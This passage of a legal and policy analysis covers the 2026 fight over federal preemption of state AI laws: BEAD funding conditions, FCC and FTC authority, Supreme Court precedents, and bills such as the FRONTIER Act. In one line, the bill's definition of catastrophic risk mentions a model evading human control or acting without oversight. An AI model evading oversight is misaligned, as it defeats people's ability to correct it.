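Commerce had published neither the list nor the BEAD notice by June 22, according to Jung. Without the list, states could not know which of their laws might cost them money. About $20 billion in BEAD funds was on hold. On June 30 Arielle Roth, whose agency within Commerce runs BEAD, promised Congress guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September the agency assigned some of the money to a new bidding round and postponed a decision on other uses, according to *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Neenan, 2026). States were still waiting for guidance at the end of that month, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's late-November account of the year's main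 federal preemption attempts included the order, the recommendations to Congress and a proposed agency statement, but no Commerce list.

If Commerce imposes the condition, states will have several grounds to challenge it. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, but said that funding conditions must be clear, related to the purpose of the money and not coercive. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court ruled that it was coercive to threaten states that refused to expand Medicaid with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money, which made up more than 10% of the average state's budget.

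Coercion is probably the states' weakest argument. Spread evenly over fifty states, $20 billion is a one-time payment of $400 million each, far below the sums at stake in *NFIB*. The states have a better argument that the condition was unclear, because they joined BEAD before anyone mentioned AI laws, and courts are wary of conditions that surprise states after they have accepted a program. The order also requires Commerce to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband deployment, apparently to prepare for a challenge that the condition is unrelated to the program. That connection would be hard to show for a law on hiring software or deepfakes.

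A more basic objection is that Congress controls federal spending. Congress set the conditions in *Dole* and *NFIB* by statute, but in 2025 it considered tying BEAD funding to state AI laws and then removed the provision. The statute that created BEAD gives Commerce some say over how states use the money, and the order limits the exclusion to what federal law allows. A court would have to decide whether that discretion extends to a state's AI policy.

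### Using the FCC and the FTC

Federal agencies can preempt state law only when Congress has given them the power to do so. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the FCC could not override state rules on how telephone companies depreciated equipment for setting in-state rates, because the Communications Act left that subject to the states. The Court did not accept the FCC's argument that it could override those rules because its own approach would better serve federal policy.

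The order gives the FCC 90 days after Commerce publishes its list to begin considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Commerce has not published the list, so the 90 days have not started. The FCC had already opened an inquiry into preempting state AI laws in September 2025. A bipartisan group of 23 state attorneys general replied that it lacked the authority, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Bipartisan AGs Urge FCC to Refrain From Preempting State AI Laws*. EPIC agreed, as did TechFreedom (2025), the think tank where Jung works, although Jung wants Congress to set federal AI policy. The FCC might have a case against a state AI rule that obstructs a telephone or broadband network, but it is much harder to see how the Communications Act covers a duty to publish an AI developer's safety plan.

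The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader authority over AI companies because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in most industries. The order gave the FTC until March 11, 2026, to explain when that ban preempts state laws requiring changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The FTC missed the deadline, then voted 2–0 on July 1 to seek comment on a proposed statement. It had not adopted a final version by late November.

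Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's view that AI companies promise, explicitly or by implication, that their systems will try to do what users ask. A company that secretly steers answers toward another goal, such as correcting what it sees as historical injustices, may therefore deceive its users. Errors caused by the limits of the technology aren't deceptive by themselves. The FTC reasons that because complying with state law is no defense, a state law that requires hidden steering conflicts with Section 5. Its announcement described Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

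News From The States pointed out that Colorado had already repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination by then. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* says the FTC also objected to the replacement because it could still make AI companies liable for discriminatory results that their customers cause.

The FTC's preemption argument is weaker because the agency accepts that a company can avoid deceiving users by telling them prominently what its system is designed to do. If a developer can adjust a model to satisfy Colorado's law and tell users about it, it can obey both that law and Section 5. The FTC would then have to argue that the Colorado law obstructs the purpose of Section 5, perhaps because fear of liability leads developers to make changes that are difficult to disclose fully. Even the International Center for Law & Economics, which had welcomed a pause on state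 AI laws, told the FTC that the established forms of implied preemption "fit poorly with the FTC Act".

EPIC replied in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that companies don't deceive anyone by obeying consumer protection laws, and are more likely to deceive people by ignoring them. It accused the FTC of threatening companies for following state law, and argued that the federal government can preempt state AI laws only through legislation. That argument goes too far if it rules out implied preemption, since an existing statute can displace a state law that conflicts with it. But a policy statement cannot create such a conflict, and courts would make the final decision. State Attorneys General (2026) also urged the FTC to drop the statement, which they said wrongly assumes that AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable.

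Even if courts accepted the FTC's theory, it would leave many state AI laws in place. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and these requirements do not change a model's answers. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) described the proposal as a fairly aggressive theory for regulating AI models. Companies could therefore face new federal liability while still having to obey most state laws.

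### Could Congress pass a moratorium with no federal rules?

Congress has far more power over state law than the president, but it cannot give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court said that a valid preemption statute must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and must regulate private actors rather than states. An AI moratorium would probably meet the first requirement under the commerce power. The second is harder to meet because the 2025 House text set no rules for AI companies. Fu and Phillips-Robins favor a reading of this requirement that would make a moratorium without such rules unconstitutional.

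The other reading, which supports Riggs's conclusion that a moratorium could be lawful, draws on how the Court treated the Airline Deregulation Act in *Murphy*. That act bars states from enacting or enforcing laws on airline prices, routes and services, which sounds like an order to states. But the Court considered it valid preemption because it in effect gave airlines a federal right to do business subject only to certain federal limits. A moratorium could likewise give AI companies a right to operate free of state AI rules. However, airlines remained subject to substantial federal regulation, and the Court did not decide whether a right without any federal rules would be enough.

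The House text may have had a better chance in court than a ban on passing laws, because it only stopped states from enforcing them. A statute that also placed real federal duties on developers would be much safer from legal challenge. The Senate's BEAD version mostly avoided this problem because states could refuse the money, but it had to meet the limits on federal funding conditions instead.

### How states responded

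States continued to pass AI laws after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within days, and Minnesota passed its ban in May with one dissenting vote in the legislature. EPIC counted around 1,400 state AI bills by mid-2026, compared with just over 1,200 in all of 2025.

The number of bills doesn't show whether federal pressure weakened them. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that legislators had moved from broad proposals to more targeted bills on children's use of chatbots, AI in the workplace and catastrophic risks. But governors had already vetoed or otherwise blocked earlier bills that they thought were too hard on the industry, so states had reasons besides federal pressure to narrow their bills.

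Colorado had also begun to back away from its original law before the order. Polis expressed reservations when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature postponed it in August 2025. The lawsuit came less than three months before the new start date of June 30, 2026, and may have hastened the rewrite or affected its terms.

Republican states were divided. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said within days of the order that "we have a right to do this". The state Senate passed an AI bill he supported, but the House did not pass it in the regular session. In Utah, the White House told legislators in February 2026 that it opposed a Republican bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, and the legislature adjourned without passing it. Many state bills fail without any federal opposition, but Utah is the clearest case in which White House pressure, applied there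 without a court ruling or a funding condition, may have stopped one.

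## What federal rules have been offered in exchange for limits on state laws?

The moratorium set no federal rules for AI companies. In a *New York Times* op-ed in June 2025, while the Senate was still debating it, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a federal standard requiring frontier developers to publish how they test their models for serious risks and what they do about the risks they find. He wrote that the standard, once adopted, could supersede state laws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies voluntarily, so the standard would mainly have bound their competitors and prevented the three companies from abandoning theirs.

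Dean Ball, who had helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, turned a similar idea into a draft bill that fall. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and barred states for three years from enforcing several kinds of AI law, including laws on algorithmic discrimination and pricing. The safety plans dealt with different problems from those state laws. For example, a tenant wrongly rejected by an algorithm would lose a state protection, and an AI company's plan for preventing cyberattacks would not help them.

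Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies ask the White House science office to waive federal regulations that stood in the way of an AI product, for two years at a time and up to ten in all. The bill would not preempt state laws, so a company with a waiver would still have to obey all of them. Cruz released the bill with a wider agenda that called for ending the patchwork of state rules, but he left that to later legislation.

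### The White House framework

The recommendations that Trump's executive order called for came out on March 20, 2026. They proposed that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress would stop states from regulating AI development, from unduly burdening otherwise lawful activities because they are done with AI, and from penalizing developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning power over data centers, and control over their own use of AI.

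The framework proposed federal protections for children but no equivalent of SB 53, California's frontier safety law, and it advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator. States would therefore have lost their frontier safety laws, with no comparable federal law to replace them.

Marsha Blackburn, whose amendment had removed the moratorium, offered more federal rules in exchange for limits on state laws. Her draft would create "one federal rulebook for AI" and place a duty of care on developers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It would also require chatbot safeguards for children and phase out Section 230. The draft matched her position during the moratorium fight.

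### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before finding Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had persuaded Trahan that Congress needed to act. In early June the two released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

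Section 121 of the draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development means what a developer does before releasing a model, such as setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep generally applicable laws, common-law claims such as negligence, and laws on activities that occur "upon or after" a model's deployment. The ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

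In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow safety plans. They would also have to hire federally licensed auditors to check their compliance every six months and judge whether their precautions were adequate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that developers would report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

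The draft would authorize $100 million a year, up from about $15 million, for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that would run the system. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue under the federal law. Trahan's office argued in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that this would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure." But under the draft's audit section, a federal lawsuit would put a state's case over the same violations on hold, so a weak federal case could delay a stronger state one.

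Most of these duties came from laws that California, New York and Illinois had already passed. Bullock still thought the federal version would be a real improvement, because Commerce could write detailed rules and license the auditors. Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits, but developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the law gives the state no explicit power to write rules for them. Bullock expected auditors to compete for this work by being undemanding. He also pointed out that California has no realistic way to reject the cursory, general safety framework that xAI publishes to comply with SB 53, whereas Commerce could set a minimum standard.

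It might not do so. Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. The draft would also make licensed auditors immune from most lawsuits over disasters caused by models they had audited, which would remove one reason for them to be careful. The audit requirement would expire after three years, on the same day as the limit on state laws, which would give both sides a reason to return to negotiations.

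### How far the June draft would reach

Some commentators argued that the draft would displace only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, along with future laws like them. If so, Congress would replace state rules on catastrophic risk with federal rules on the same subject. Bullock thought that would be "a very reasonable compromise," but he doubted that courts would read the draft so narrowly.

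Bullock's argument depends on the words "specifically regulating," which no existing preemption statute uses. The phrase is narrower than the common phrase "relating to," which can cover any state law connected to the subject. But it seems broader than "expressly regulates," the phrase in the federal law on spam email, which tells courts to look at what a state law says on its face. Bullock therefore expected courts to look at a law's practical effect.

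He relied partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, and California argued that it was regulating sales. The Court replied that the sales ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, and that otherwise any state could get around the federal law by writing its rules as limits on sales. By the same logic, a state could not avoid section 121 by addressing a law to companies that deploy AI if they could comply only by having the model retrained.

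On this reading, Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace California's AB 2013, Texas's TRAIGA and Colorado's new SB 26-189. He was unsure about child-safety chatbot laws such as Idaho's, which apply to chatbot operators but might require an operator to change how the underlying model was trained.

The comparison with the meat case is imperfect. Bullock acknowledged that the federal statutes in his examples had broader preemption language than the draft. The draft also expressly protects laws on what happens after deployment, and a rule about what a chatbot may say to a child fits that description well. A court could reasonably decide that the exception protects such a rule, even if the easiest way to comply is to retrain the model.

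But Trahan's office said the draft would preempt more than frontier safety laws. It listed AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, and part of SB 942, a California law on watermarking AI-generated content. The office defended preempting AB 2013 by saying that the law burdens startups and open-source developers as well as large companies. The draft offered voluntary federal standards in place of California's watermarking mandate. For these two laws, much of the exchange was therefore deregulation.

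Bullock was more concerned about laws that states had not yet written. He expected support for stricter state laws to grow along with AI's risks in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the ban would have been in force. He called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." He thought state laws on child safety and consumer protection did far more for Americans than the draft would.

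### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan answered some of these criticisms with a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on July 23. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dropped the general ban on state laws about AI development. Section 9 would instead stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting.

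The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

The federal duties would increase with a developer's size:

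| Developer | Main federal duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety plan, hire an independent auditor every year, and report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
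| More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also retain a federally licensed organization to assess whether precautions are adequate |

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding of risk. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison.

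The FRONTIER Act would limit federal as well as state action against developers. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by issuing an order under the act. The developer could demand a hearing and later challenge a final order in court. In June the administration had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

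#### What section 9 would do to existing laws

Whether existing state laws remain enforceable depends on the word "new," which the bill does not define. If a new obligation is one that a state creates after the federal act becomes law, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would all stand. If it is one that goes beyond the federal act's obligations, California could no longer enforce any disclosure or reporting duty in SB 53 that was stricter than its federal counterpart. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office says the clause is "aimed at" these three state laws, which supports the second reading. But a court would give more weight to the bill's own words and might resolve the doubt in the states' favor.

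Section 9 does not preempt AB 2013, because that law's training-data summaries don't concern catastrophic risk. It expressly protects state laws on children's safety and preserves generally applicable laws and states' rules for their own use of AI. States could regulate companies that deploy AI, as long as they did not impose duties on how developers build, test or release models. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since section 9 doesn't cover them.

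But unlike the June draft's ban, which would end after three years, section 9 has no end date, so a state that found the federal rules inadequate could not wait for it to expire. The bill would let Commerce raise the computing threshold for federal oversight but not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

The incident-reporting clause also doesn't match the federal reporting duty, because the clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" while the duty applies only to developers of frontier models. Read literally, the clause could stop a state from requiring reports from a smaller developer that had no federal duty to make them. A court might read it more narrowly because its heading refers to "frontier AI," but Congress could avoid the question by using the same definition in both places.

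Trahan has since proposed turning section 9 into a floor, which would let states be stricter than federal law. The three approaches would affect state laws differently:

| State law | June draft | July bill, section 9 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, on frontier safety | Displaced for three years | **Uncertain:** depends on the meaning of "new" | Stricter provisions stand |
| AB 2013, on training-data summaries | Probably displaced for three years | Stands | Stands, if the floor covers the same subjects as section 9 |
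| A child-safety chatbot law | **Uncertain:** depends on whether courts see it as regulating development | Stands | Stands |

### The turn toward a floor

In the fall of 2026, members of Congress and AI companies produced competing proposals. In the Senate, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that the Thune–Klobuchar effort seemed far from a deal. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would try to pass a bill of their choosing between the November elections and the start of the new Congress.

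Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. It would have let the government block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The company had opposed the moratorium a year earlier, but Amodei's original proposal had also allowed a federal standard to replace state laws, so the dispute was over how many laws it should replace.

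On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she called "floor preemption." Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that there were two more proposals by early December, neither of which would preempt stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. The government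 could also limit how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities. Most of these measures would not start for 18 months, but states could act in the meantime because the federal rules would set only a minimum that states could exceed.

#### What each side would give up

Supporters of a single national rule think a federal floor defeats the purpose, because developers would take on new federal duties and still have to follow the laws of fifty states, any of which could go further. CCIA, the technology trade group, warned Connecticut's governor in May that a broad state AI bill risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment," but he signed it anyway. A federal floor would not have stopped him, and it would not stop the strictest large state from setting the rules for everyone, which was Thierer's complaint about California and New York.

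A federal floor for frontier safety would probably place little extra burden on companies at first. The three state laws have much the same structure, and where they differ, a company can often comply with all of them by following the strictest. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline. The burden would grow if states began to require different tests or kinds of audit.

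It would also be hard to tell which law is more protective. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the states' definitions in some respects and narrower in others. If the revised act has similar differences, developers and states will argue about them in court.

States and safety groups have a stronger objection to a ceiling, at least while the federal rules are untested. Under a ceiling, a mistake in the federal statute would bind every state until Congress fixed it, and Congress has not yet passed a general AI law. Weak enforcement would do much the same damage, although letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties would help. An expiration date would limit both problems, so the June draft's three-year term is easier to defend than section 9's open-ended one. But section 9 is easier to defend on scope,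 because it replaces most of the state law it preempts with federal rules on the same subject.

A federal floor, which states could exceed, gives developers less reason to support a bill, but they may soon face federal duties even if no bill passes. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Agreeing to such audits was one of the main concessions developers could have offered Congress in exchange for preemption, and they will lose it if the requirement holds.

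Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new version will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto it. His March framework asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development at all, but the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would not do that.
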